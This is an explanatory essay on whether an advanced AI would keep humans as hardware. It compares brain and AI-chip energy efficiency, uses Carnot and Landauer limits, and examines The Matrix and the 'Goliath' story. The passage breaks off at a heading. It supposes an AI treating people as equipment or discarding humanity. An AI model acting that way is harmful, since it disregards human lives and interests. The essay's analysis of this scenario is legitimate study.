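# Would an advanced AI find humans useful as a substrate for computation and storage?

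## The question, and the argument broken into steps

Some people claim that an advanced AI would find humans useful as a substrate, meaning that human brains and bodies would serve as its hardware. A substrate is the physical material that carries out a computation or holds data, such as silicon in a computer, nervous tissue in an animal or DNA in a cell. People usually present the claim as a reason for optimism. If brains compute and remember with fewer resources than chips do, even an AI with no affection for humanity would have a practical motive to keep people rather than replace them with machines. The question draws on neuroscience, the physics of computation and economics, and many people first met it in science fiction, especially in arguments about the 1999 film *The Matrix*.

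The strongest argument that an AI would find humans useful is about efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb, yet it sees, plans, talks, learns new things from a few examples and holds memories for decades. The DNA in human cells packs more data into a gram than any drive on the market. Roughly eight billion brains already exist, drawing about 160 gigawatts in total. They grow from food and repair some of their own damage, and people produce new ones without a chip factory. On this view, an AI that cared only about getting the most computation out of a limited energy supply would be foolish to throw all that away. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't depend on the AI being kind.

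### Watts, joules, bits and operations

Energy is measured in joules, and lifting a small apple by one metre takes about one joule. A watt is one joule per second. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, which, spread over the 86,400 seconds of a day, gives just under 100 watts for the whole body. The brain uses 20 watts, about a fifth of that, so the result of a comparison between people and machines can differ considerably depending on which number the writer uses.

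A bit is the smallest unit of data, a choice between two possibilities such as 0 and 1. An operation is one basic step of computation. On a chip built for AI, the usual operation is one multiplication followed by one addition. For a brain, writers usually count one signal passing one synapse, the junction where one neuron signals another, as an operation. Treating that as equal to the chip's multiply-and-add is a debatable convention. Dividing operations per second by watts gives operations per joule, the ordinary measure of energy efficiency. These numbers are large, so people write them as powers of ten (10¹⁴ is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros) and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude.

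A web essay of April 2026, *How Sad Would an ASI Feel For Destroying Humanity*, is a typical example of the argument in these units. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 20 watts, or 5 × 10¹² operations per joule, and that the best silicon performs 10⁹ per joule. It then says the brain is ahead by seven to eight orders of magnitude and concludes that discarding eight billion "self-replicating, ultra-efficient nodes" would be irrational on thermodynamic grounds alone. But its own figures give a ratio of 5,000, which is less than four orders of magnitude. Barr's *The Matrix*, a fan's guide to the franchise, gives a ratio of about 100,000 and attributes it only to "scientists". These numbers illustrate how people make the argument but are not evidence for it.

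### Four ways to use a human

"Useful as a substrate" covers several proposals that need different evidence.

- The AI could treat people as a power source and collect the energy that their bodies give off.
- It could treat them as processors and run its own calculations on living brains.
- It could treat them as storage, writing data into brains or into the DNA of living people and reading it back later.
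- It could use human cells or molecules with no person attached, such as neurons grown in a dish or DNA made to order in a laboratory.

Using humans as a power source tends to come up first because the idea is so familiar, but a power source is not strictly a substrate, since it neither computes nor stores data. The use of cells and molecules causes more confusion. A good result with neurons in a dish, or with data written into synthetic DNA, is evidence about biology as a material, but people often cite such results as though they were reasons to keep humans.

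An AI might also want humans as workers rather than as hardware. A worker is asked for a result and uses their own mind to find a way to it, whereas a person used as a processor runs somebody else's program, and their own thoughts are at best irrelevant. The two roles are easy to confuse. In *Why do the machines need humans?* (2009), the screenwriter John August proposed that the machines in *The Matrix* should have used people as "organic CPUs" (central processors). But the line of dialogue he wrote to explain the change praises the human brain for imagining and creating, which sounds more like a reason to use people as workers.

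An AI might also preserve humans out of curiosity. The essay *AI Needs Us?* argues that human society is too complex for any model to capture in full, so an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would keep the original to observe. This argument treats humans as something to study, so it does not depend on the brain's ability to run on 20 watts. Commenters objected that there are always more digits of pi to learn as well, and that an AI could use the atoms in human bodies to compute them. Another commenter thought the AI would need real people only until it had calibrated its simulations of them.

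Finally, an AI might care about people or obey a rule that protects them. *How Sad Would an ASI Feel For Destroying Humanity* mixes several of these reasons with its thermodynamic argument, describing people as a source of novelty and new values, and as a backup civilisation in case of catastrophe. Any of these reasons could hold even if brains were terrible computers, so none of them shows that brains would be useful for computation.

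### Why a body is a poor power source

Lana and Lilly Wachowski's film *The Matrix* made the idea of humans as a power source famous. People have blotted out the sun to cut the machines off from solar power, but have still lost the war. The machines keep their captives in pods, dreaming a shared simulation. *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?*, by the software engineer David Wheeler (2017), quotes in full the speech in which the rebel leader Morpheus explains why. According to Morpheus, each person gives off more than 25,000 BTUs of heat and out-produces a 120-volt battery in electricity, and the machines met all their energy needs by adding "a form of fusion" to this supply.

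A BTU, or British thermal unit, is a unit of energy equal to about 1,055 joules. Morpheus never says over what period the body produces 25,000 of them. Wheeler cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 BTUs per person per day, so 25,000 BTUs is about two and a half to four days' worth of body heat. The estimate is equivalent to 73 to 122 watts, which is consistent with the 100 watts that an ordinary diet provides.

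The trouble is the temperature of that heat. Any engine that turns heat into useful work needs a hot side and a cold side, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out in the 1820s that there is a ceiling on how much of the heat it can convert. In modern form the ceiling is

maximum fraction = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature),

with both temperatures in kelvin, which are degrees Celsius plus 273. A body at 37 °C is at 310 kelvin and a room at 20 °C is at 293. The sum is 1 − 293/310, or about 5%. A perfect engine wrapped around a resting person would therefore get about 5 watts of work out of 100 watts of food. A real one would get less, because skin is cooler than the body's core and no engine reaches the Carnot limit. Wheeler mentions a device from the University of Colorado Boulder that does harvest body heat; it suits wristwatches.

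If the food were burned instead in an ordinary steam power station, which turns about a third of the energy in its fuel into electricity, the same 100 watts of food would yield more than 30 watts, about six times what a perfect engine gets from the person. The engine would get more from body heat in colder surroundings, and the world of the film is presumably cold, but the surroundings would have to be around −65 °C for the engine to match the power station. Exercise would not close the gap either, because the people in the pods are lying down and, by Wheeler's figure, the body turns only about 25% of its food into work, which is still less than the power station manages.

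The machines also could not keep the living fed on the dead. In a 1999 online chat with fans, excerpted in the blog post *Q&A RELOADED* (2003), the Wachowskis explained that the machines liquefy the dead and feed them to the living. The astronomer and novelist Mike Brotherton (2009) estimated that a body yields about 100 pounds of meat. At a typical 8 million joules per kilogram, that would feed one person for about six weeks, and the body took years to grow. Brotherton also argued that if the machines have enough fusion energy to grow food for everybody, they would get more energy by using it directly.

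Wheeler avoids the problem by dropping energy as the machines' real motive. In this fan theory, Wheeler supposes that the machines' laws require everything to have a purpose, and that "power source" is a legal fiction that lets them avoid genocide. Wheeler in effect concedes that the machines keep people for some reason other than usefulness.

So the power-source proposal fails, and no future technology could make it work, because the Carnot limit applies to any engine. The same argument doesn't rule out the other proposals, because a computer doesn't need to power itself. Every computer takes in energy and gives off heat. The relevant measure for a processor or a memory is how much useful work it does per joule of energy it takes in.

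### Did the film-makers first have processors in mind?

Many viewers have noticed that the film would make more sense with people as processors. According to a popular story, the Wachowskis originally wrote the captives as parts of a vast computer, and the studio made them switch to batteries because it feared that audiences would not follow. The evidence for this is thin. Game Rant reported in 2021 that the Wachowskis "have said" they planned a neural network, but it gave no source and considered the part about the studio unlikely. Screen Rant wrote that the Wachowskis supposedly revealed they "originally had a different idea" in a commentary on the box set *The Ultimate Matrix Collection*. That is hard to reconcile with the set, whose two commentary tracks on the films come from a pair of philosophers who liked them and a group of critics who did not. The Wachowskis contributed a written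 statement. A blogger writes in *Animals in The Matrix* that the studio story makes a certain amount of sense, but reports having found no evidence for it.

The processor idea does appear in an official *Matrix* short story, Neil Gaiman's "Goliath". Barr dates its appearance on the film's website to 1999. According to JWE's *Neil Gaiman's “Goliath”*, Gaiman wrote it after reading the script. In the plot summary in *Matrix Comics*, on the fan site Matrix Resolutions, a missile strike kills two hundred thousand people whom the machines had connected in parallel as a central processing unit, and the narrator's simulated world melts away until a backup takes over. The narrator later describes humanity as "central processing units or just cheap memory chips" for a computer the size of the world, which covers both the processor and storage proposals.

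Gaiman may have found the idea in a draft or thought of it himself as an improvement. The testimony from around the film's release points to batteries. In *The Matrix* (Probst, 1999), an article for *American Cinematographer*, the cinematographer Bill Pope described machines that put people in pods, "using them as batteries". In the same article, Lana Wachowski recalls that Hollywood found the script "too complicated and too dense". She was talking about the whole script, but her remark could easily have started the rumour. The Wachowskis also told fans in the 1999 chat that they had done little rewriting, but the question was about rewriting during the shoot, so their answer doesn't rule out changes to earlier drafts. Screen Rant notes that the plot of the 2021 sequel is based on a power shortage among the machines.

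### The five steps

Leaving aside the power source, the argument that an AI would keep us because brains are efficient depends on five separate claims.

1. Biology computes or stores data with fewer resources than the machines the AI has or could build. The last three words matter. A brain that beat every chip on sale today might lose to the chips of ten years from now, and an AI with long plans would care about those. Physics leaves them a lot of room, since the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit must release, lies far below what brains or chips spend on an operation. Energy is also only one of the resources in question, alongside matter, space and time.

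2. The AI can put that capacity to its own uses. A waterfall would keep a supercomputer busy for years if anyone tried to simulate every droplet, yet nobody can do their accounts on a waterfall. In the same way, 10¹⁴ synaptic signals per second are of no use to an AI unless it can get a problem into the tissue, make the tissue work on that problem and get the answer out, all for less than it saves. The synapses are already busy, too, with running a person. "Goliath" gets round this by supposing that the machines take most of each brain and leave its owner a tiny fraction to dream with.

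3. The advantage survives the cost of a whole person. Moving from the brain's 20 watts to the body's 100 cuts any lead in efficiency by a factor of five at once, and that is before anyone has grown the food, heated the building, treated the illnesses or waited two decades for a child to grow up. Defenders can fairly reply that eight billion people already exist, so that the AI gets the first generation's upbringing free. It would still have to feed them, and they would still age.

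4. The AI needs the person. If neurons in a dish would do the same work, or DNA in a test tube would hold the same data, then the efficiency of biology is a reason to keep tissue or molecules, and the rest of the human is overhead.

5. An AI that found people useful would keep them alive, and in a condition they would accept. The pods in *The Matrix* meet the first half of this and fail the second. "Goliath" fails both. The machines design its narrator as a pilot, with a large frame and quick reactions, and send him out to destroy an alien ship. He succeeds, and then learns that he has about two hours of air and no way home, because the machines had judged a return trip too expensive.

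The argument needs all five steps to hold. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 33%. At 50% per step, the conclusion gets about 3%. The steps also have to be established separately for computation and for storage. Showing that DNA stores data densely doesn't show that an AI could compute with a human cortex, and a brain could be an excellent processor but very bad at storing someone else's data.

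The consequences for people also depend on which step fails. If the first fails, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in effect maintain when they argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, the AI has no use for biology as hardware, and people must hope it has some other reason to keep them. If the first three steps hold but the fourth fails, the enthusiasts are right about biology, but the AI would use tanks of living neurons that were never part of a person. Failure at the fifth step is the worst case for the people concerned, because the AI would want human bodies and have the means to use them, and nothing in the argument from efficiency would stop it from treating them as equipment.

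## How much work a brain does per joule, compared with AI chips

The first step of the argument is that biology computes with fewer resources than machines do. People usually support it by comparing power. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (Feng and Du, 2026), for example, compares the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that the largest AI models draw in training, and concludes that the brain is ahead by many orders of magnitude. But power doesn't measure how much work gets done. A full bus burns more fuel than a car but less per passenger. Training also happens only once, and millions of people can then use the finished model.

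A fair comparison needs a unit of work that brains and chips both perform. That unit could be an elementary operation or a finished result, such as a word or a correct answer. The brain compares much better with chips per joule when the unit is an operation.

### Operations per joule

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, estimated the brain's efficiency from three numbers. (A MAC, or multiply-accumulate, is the multiply-and-add of an AI chip.) The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. An average neuron fires about 0.7 times a second, and each time it sends a signal to the synapses it forms on other cells. The brain's power is 20 watts. So

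operations per joule = synapses × signals per second ÷ watts,

which is 10¹⁴ × 0.7 ÷ 20 = 3.5 × 10¹² with the lower number of synapses and 3.5 × 10¹³ with the higher, or 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. The whole of that tenfold range comes from uncertainty about the number of synapses. The firing rate is uncertain too, and doubling it would double the result.

Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that treating a synaptic signal as a multiplication oversimplifies it. A synapse releases its chemicals only some of the time, and partly at random. Its effect depends on timing, and dendrites, the receiving branches of a neuron, do more with incoming signals than add them up. But a synapse's strength has only roughly 26 distinguishable levels, or about 4.7 bits of information, so it makes sense to compare it with a chip doing similarly coarse arithmetic. Chips can represent numbers with 16, 8 or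 4 bits, and using fewer bits saves energy. In a survey of 170 accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic), Olin-Ammentorp found that most fell short of even 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some of those using 4-bit and 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded that figure.

Chips have improved since. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) lists the peak speeds of Nvidia's data-centre chips up to the Rubin R200 of 2026. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the power of an R200 at 1,800 to 2,300 watts and the older B200 at about 1,000. Dividing speed by power gives the peak efficiencies in the table below. Chip makers count a multiply-and-add as two operations, but it is counted as one here, so the figures are half what their specifications imply.

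| Hardware | Number format | Peak or sustained | Trillion multiply-and-adds per joule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | peak | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4-bit | peak | 3.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 8-bit | peak | 3.8–4.9 |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 4-bit | peak | 7.6–9.7 |
| Apple M5 neural engine | 16-bit | sustained | 1.1 |
| Nvidia B300, attention only | 4-bit | sustained | 1.1 |
| Human brain, synaptic signals | about 4.7-bit | sustained | 3.5–35 |

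A peak figure is what a chip would achieve if every arithmetic unit were always busy, but real programs spend much of their time waiting for data. The sustained figures come from tests. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports 2.3 trillion operations per joule, before halving, for a small AI unit inside a computer chip that draws only a few watts. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes tests on Nvidia's B300 of attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. The B300 sustained about 3,100 trillion operations a second, a little under a third of its listed peak of 10,000 trillion. The table assumes that the chip drew its full rated power of 1,400 watts, so its true efficiency may be a little higher.

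At its peak, the newest chip falls within the brain's range. But the brain's figure is an average of what neurons actually do, so it is fairer to compare it with the chips' sustained figures, and on those the brain does about 3 to 30 times as much work per joule. Even this understates the brain's advantage, because a chip's total includes some wasted operations, while the count of synaptic signals leaves out the brain's equivalent. Feng and Du note that a silent neuron uses little energy, whereas chips typically carry out multiplications even when most of the numbers are zero.

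### Why another estimate puts the brain further ahead

Sharma, writing in May 2026, still estimates that the brain does roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much work per joule as chips in sustained use. Little of the disagreement is about chips, since Sharma's assumed 10¹² operations per joule is within a factor of about two of the measurements above. Sharma gets this number by dividing the peak figures by about ten to allow for moving data, cooling and idle time.

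The disagreement is mostly about the brain. Olin-Ammentorp's numbers imply 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, while Sharma estimates 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, with a central value of 10¹⁶. According to Sharma, the bottom of that range counts only signals crossing synapses, and the higher estimates add processing inside dendrites, slower chemical signals and the activity of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). To reach 10¹⁶ with synaptic signals alone, each synapse would have to carry 10 to 100 signals a second, far more than the average of 0.7. Most of the operations in Sharma's central estimate must therefore happen inside cells.

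Whether that work should count depends on the purpose. Someone who wanted to simulate a brain faithfully might have to reproduce the dendrites and the chemistry, and the higher count is a reasonable guide to how much computation that would take. But a process that takes a lot of computation to simulate, such as the movement of droplets in a waterfall, isn't necessarily useful to an AI that wants its own calculations done. For an AI choosing hardware, Olin-Ammentorp's lower count is more relevant, though it may miss some useful computation in the dendrites.

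To illustrate the gap, Sharma says that a 20-watt cortex outperforms AI hardware drawing hundreds or thousands of watts on the same pattern-recognition task. If brains were that much more efficient in general, measurements of energy used per completed task should show it.

### Joules per word

Before language models, nobody could make such measurements, because no machine could do the tasks that people found interesting. Olin-Ammentorp points out that people converse at about 200 words a minute, or 3.3 words a second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 3.3 gives about 6 joules per word. A slow speaker at 100 words a minute uses 12 joules per word, and a fast one at 300 uses 4.

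Language models produce tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Olin-Ammentorp assumed two tokens per word when analyzing published measurements of 12 models on Nvidia's H100 and its successor. The models used clearly less energy per word than a human speaker.

Chung, Wu and colleagues have since measured 46 models on H100 and B200 chips (*Where Do the Joules Go?*, 2026). Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 0.15 joules per token in ordinary conversation on a B200. At two tokens per word, that is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of what the speaker's brain uses. The B200 typically needed 35% less energy than the H100 at comparable response speeds, so the older chip would probably use closer to 0.5 joules per word.

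These figures cover only the accelerator. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) cites a finding by Google that the whole system, including ordinary processors, idle machines and cooling, uses about 1.7 times as much energy. That raises the B200's figure to about 0.5 joules per word, still a twelfth of what the speaker uses. Larger models narrow the gap. One of the 86 models that Yang and Armour tested, a version of Qwen with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), used roughly 3 joules per token, or 6 joules per word, the same as the speaker.

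If an AI wants only words from a person, it should count all 20 watts that the person's brain uses while speaking. The brain is also seeing, hearing, keeping the person upright and regulating their body, but Olin-Ammentorp replies that these functions are not "optional", meaning that nobody can switch off the rest of the brain and power only the language areas. An AI that could also use what the person saw and heard would get more from the same 20 watts.

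A bigger problem is that joules per word is a fair comparison only if the words are equally good. Someone writing careful prose at 500 finished words an hour uses 144 joules of brain energy per word, 24 times the figure for speech. A sentence from a mid-sized language model may also be worth less than one from an expert.

### Hidden words and hard questions

Many newer models also generate far more text than they show, because they reason through a problem at length before answering. These hidden tokens use energy too. Chung and colleagues compared Qwen 3 32B with and without this reasoning. Without reasoning, an average response in conversation took 627 tokens and 95 joules. With reasoning, an average response to a difficult problem took 7,035 tokens and 2,192 joules, 23 times as much energy. It had eleven times as many tokens, and each token used about twice as much energy because long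 texts fill the chip's memory and leave room for fewer requests at once. A brain uses 2,192 joules in 110 seconds. Across all the models tested, the average for the difficult problems was 4,625 joules, which a brain uses in just under four minutes.

The extra energy doesn't always produce a better answer. When Yang and Armour switched on reasoning in the same model, energy use rose by a factor of 3.7 on average, and the typical improvement across seven tests was 4.5 points out of 100. In 8 of 44 cases the score fell, partly because models reached the limit on answer length.

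The best way to hold quality fixed is to count only correct answers. Yang and Armour did this for the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. Models that scored above 80% used between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours per correct answer, depending on the model and the hardware. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.) Human contestants get three hours for 15 questions, and a brain uses 60 watt-hours in that time. A contestant's brain therefore uses 4 watt-hours per correct answer if they solve all 15 problems, and 12 if they solve five.

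Including the rest of the system, using Google's factor of 1.7, raises the models' range to about 2.6 to 85 watt-hours. The most efficient model still uses somewhat less energy than a perfect human contestant, while the least efficient uses about 20 times as much. An AI choosing hardware would pick the most efficient model, so on this test it would have no energy reason to prefer a brain. But that model's advantage over a very good human mathematician would be small, much smaller than the factor of 12 or 20 for conversation.

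Ordinary chatbot answers fall between these cases. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) lists the figures that companies have released: a median of 0.24 watt-hours for Google's Gemini, a median of 0.31 from Microsoft's researchers and an average of 0.34 for OpenAI's ChatGPT. A brain uses that much energy in about 43 to 61 seconds. Google's figure, explained in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), comes from its working data centres and includes the equipment around the accelerators. A brain uses the same amount of energy while a person speaks about 144 words.

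Garland and Heneghan warn against estimating total energy use by multiplying such a figure by the number of questions people ask. In their model of AI use at Australian universities, the most demanding 10% of requests consumed about 60% of the energy. A user's request can also trigger many further calls to the model, especially when it is working as an agent on a task with several steps. They estimate that simple multiplication understates present use by a factor of about 3.4. So a minute of brain energy is a fair estimate for a routine answer, but an AI agent could use hundreds or thousands of times more on a long task, as a person would.

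### Why chips need company

Nearly all the good results for chips depend on batching, which means processing many requests together. To produce one token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, or 35 gigabytes in all. Reading them once from an older kind of server memory takes about 1.1 joules. That reading produces only one token if the chip is serving one person, but if it is serving 32 people, the same reading can produce a token for each of them, which lowers the energy for reading memory to about 0.03 joules per token.

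Olin-Ammentorp models the cost roughly as

energy per token = m + k ÷ b,

where k is the energy needed to fetch the model, b is the number of requests in the batch and m is the energy that each request needs for its own arithmetic. As the batch grows, the shared cost shrinks towards nothing, and only m is left.

The saving from batching varies in practice. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that, in tests on a small model, processing 16 requests together cut energy use by a factor of 6.3 when each came with a short text, but only 1.2 when the texts were eight times longer. The chip has to process each person's text separately, so m dominates when texts are long. Batching also makes each user wait longer for the next token.

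A machine with only one user is much less efficient. Adolf calculates that an Apple desktop computer running a model with 27 billion parameters spends up to 15 joules per token. At two tokens per word, that is up to 30 joules per word, five times as much as a human speaker. Storing the parameters at 4 bits instead of 16 would cut this to perhaps 8 or 10 joules, still more than the brain needs. Tests on lightly used machines also explain some of the high published estimates. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that public estimates of energy per query differ by more than a factor of ten, and that small-scale tests tend to overstate what large deployments use. An early measurement without batching, cited in Google's paper, came to 4 watt-hours per prompt, about 17 times Google's own median, though the model and chips were also different.

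The brain is efficient without batching. It handles one stream of experience, responds within a fraction of a second and keeps its memory in the same place as its processing, so it has no parameters to fetch. That is an advantage for anything that must act alone and quickly, such as a robot far from a data centre. It matters much less to an AI with a data centre, which could fill the batches itself by running many copies or working on many problems at once. In the conversation test, one B200 handled 512 conversations at once. At about 1,000 watts for the chip, that is about 2 watts per conversation, a tenth of the power a brain uses.

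### Claims of a gap in the millions

Some estimates put the brain much further ahead than Olin-Ammentorp or Sharma does. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, claim that the brain is seven to eight orders of magnitude more energy-efficient than silicon and reaches 79% of the efficiency allowed by the Landauer limit on erasing bits.

1. They suppose that the timing of a neuron's signals can carry information down to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which they take as the shortest interval that physics allows. This gives the brain a capacity of about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes.
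2. They suppose that the brain works through all of this every 50 milliseconds, and they count every 192 bits (two 64-bit inputs and a 64-bit output) as one operation. The result is 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
3. They charge each operation with the erasure of 128 bits. At body temperature, the Landauer limit then requires at least 2.37 watts.
4. They divide 2.37 by 3 watts, their figure for the part of the brain's power that goes on computing and communicating, and get 79%.

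The calculation depends on the first assumption, which is not believable. A neuron's electrical pulse lasts about a millisecond, in a warm and noisy cell, and no known mechanism could send or read a signal with a precision of 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Ma and Guo say that the biological limit is unknown and may lie between attoseconds and picoseconds, which is at least 10²⁵ times coarser. Their operation count is between 9,000 and 90,000 times Olin-Ammentorp's. Using even the higher of Olin-Ammentorp's counts in step 3 lowers the minimum power to about 0.0003 watts and the 79% to about 0.01%.

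The closeness of 2.37 watts to 3 watts shows only that Ma and Guo's estimate doesn't break the laws of physics. They treat it as evidence that the estimate is reasonable, but any lower estimate would pass the same test more easily.

The paper's own figures give the brain a smaller lead over a good chip than the paper claims. It lists the RTX 4090, a graphics card, at 82.5 trillion operations a second on 450 watts. By its estimate, the brain, running on 20 watts, performs 1.7 million times as many operations per joule. Only the general-purpose processors in its table, which are a poor choice for AI work, trail the brain by a factor of more than ten million.

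Comparing different kinds of work can also produce a gap of that size. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) credits the brain with 10¹⁸ operations a second, at 0.02 femtojoules each (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). It also estimates that fetching one 64-bit number from a computer's main memory takes about 1,300 picojoules, or 1.3 million femtojoules, which is 65 million times as much energy as one of those brain operations. But the paper's count of brain operations is more than a thousand times Olin-Ammentorp's, and a well-run chip uses each fetched number many times.

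Out-of-date chip figures account for the rest of the brain's apparent lead. The April 2026 essay that used thermodynamics to argue that discarding humanity would be irrational put the best silicon at 10⁹ operations per joule. Apple's M5 sustains about a thousand times that. Correcting this figure alone, while keeping the essay's estimate for the brain, reduces the brain's lead from a factor of 5,000 to between 4 and 5.

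### What an AI choosing hardware would compare

An AI choosing what to run its work on would compare the energy each option needs to finish a task at the required quality and speed. Synaptic operations would matter only if the AI could direct them to that task. The brain's lead of 3 to 30 times in raw operations is therefore closer to an upper limit on the possible energy saving than an estimate of it. The comparison by words and answers favors the brain in one respect, because it measures people on tasks they are already good at, done in their own way.

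Energy is also only part of the cost of computing. Yang and Armour put the price of the accelerators for one workload at roughly $24,000 to $34,000, and the electricity to run them at $500 to $1,700 a year. Hardware that used no energy would save only a modest fraction of the total cost, unless it was also cheap to obtain.

Comparing energy use per finished task works only for tasks that both brains and machines can do. If no machine can do a job, a brain is the better choice however much energy it uses. But this is a reason to employ people for their skills rather than as a computing substrate, and it lasts only until a machine can do the job.

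A weak form of step 1 still holds against the machines of 2026. The brain probably still does more elementary operations per joule than a chip in sustained use, and it keeps an advantage on single streams of work that can't share a chip. Mid-sized models on busy chips are already at least ten times as energy-efficient as the brain at conversation, and the best of them are slightly more efficient at competition mathematics. All of these comparisons count only the brain's own 20 watts, not the other 80 that keep the body alive.

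## How much more efficient than a brain a computer could be

Step 1 also covers machines that an AI could build later. Nobody knows what those machines will look like, but physics sets a minimum for the energy that some steps of computation use. No future machine can be much more efficient than a brain if brains work close to that minimum, but if they work far above it, any efficiency lead they have over today's chips is probably temporary.

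### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found the minimum in 1961. It applies to erasing information, and the derivation is short.

1. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one.
2. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero.
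3. Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
4. Temperature is the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Adding an amount of entropy S to surroundings at temperature T takes T × S joules, which end up as heat.

The result is the Landauer limit:

minimum energy per erased bit = kT ln 2.

Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, puts the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at body temperature (310 kelvin) at 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), notes kept by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jess Riedel describes the limit as little more than a rewriting of the definition of temperature. The formula covers only the simplest case, as the physicist David Wolpert explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). In general, the minimum energy is T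 times the drop in entropy, so a bit that is already 0 nine times out of ten takes less than half as much energy to erase as one that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules gives a maximum of about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Joseph Carlsmith, who interviewed both physicists, rounded this to 10²² and asked whether it was a valid upper limit. Riedel was convinced that it was. Wolpert accepted it as a first estimate but thought a rigorous version would take a large research project, because the brain keeps taking in new inputs and runs many computations at once.

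The brain sends an estimated 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic signals a second, far below this ceiling. At that limit, the brain's power would be enough for 10 million to 100 million bit erasures per signal.

A factor of 10 million or more overstates how much energy the brain wastes, because an operation can require more than one bit erasure. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them erases up to 16 bits. A multiplier built from ordinary logic gates also discards intermediate results at hundreds of steps, and a synapse stores its strength and sometimes changes it. The brain uses 600,000 to 6 million times the minimum energy if each signal needs 16 erasures, and 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum if each needs 1,000.

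Both physicists expected the brain to be far from the limit. Riedel pointed out that most of what goes on in a brain is cell maintenance and other chemistry that computes nothing, and that biological systems sometimes use gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Wolpert had helped to show that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, come within about two orders of magnitude of the limit. He expected neurons to do much worse, but admitted that he didn't know. In 2020 he put silicon seven or eight orders of magnitude above the limit. The best sustained figures for chips in the previous section are still about 20 million times the 16-bit minimum, so chips have even more room to improve than brains do.

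### Cannell's case that the brain is near a practical limit

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is the most detailed argument on the other side. Cannell thinks the bare Landauer limit is the wrong standard because no practical computer could get near it. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the best possible "given its size" when judged by a more realistic standard.

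Cannell's essay is about how fast AI could improve. Yudkowsky had said that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, which would leave an AI a lot of room to design better hardware for itself. Cannell argued that there is much less room. The essay doesn't try to show that an AI would keep people, but step 1 of the argument holds in the long run only if something like Cannell's conclusion is true.

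*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by a writer using the name DaemonicSigil, disputes each of Cannell's three main premises.

#### Reliable bits

A physical bit needs an energy barrier between its two states, or the random jostling of atoms will flip it. The Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. By Cannell's figures, a bit with a barrier that low ends up in the wrong state 49% of the time, and one with a barrier of 0.1 eV does so about 1% of the time. A chip switches billions of transistors billions of times a second, so even a 1% error rate is far too high. Cannell estimates that reliable, fast computing needs about 1 eV per bit, about 50 times the Landauer limit.

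DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high barrier but denies that the machine has to lose the energy it puts in. A cyclist who climbs a hill gets most of the energy back on the way down, provided they don't brake. Similarly, a well-designed circuit could recover most of a bit's energy when it erases the bit, and lose only kT ln 2. Cannell cites a paper by the reversible-computing researcher Michael Frank in support of the higher figure, but DaemonicSigil notes that Frank makes the same distinction there between the energy in a bit and the energy lost.

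Cannell answered in the comments that ordinary chips and brains do lose all of it, and that erasing a bit at exactly kT ln 2 would take unlimited time. The second point is true, but it doesn't make 1 eV the minimum, because a circuit can get closer to the Landauer limit by working more slowly.

#### Multiplication

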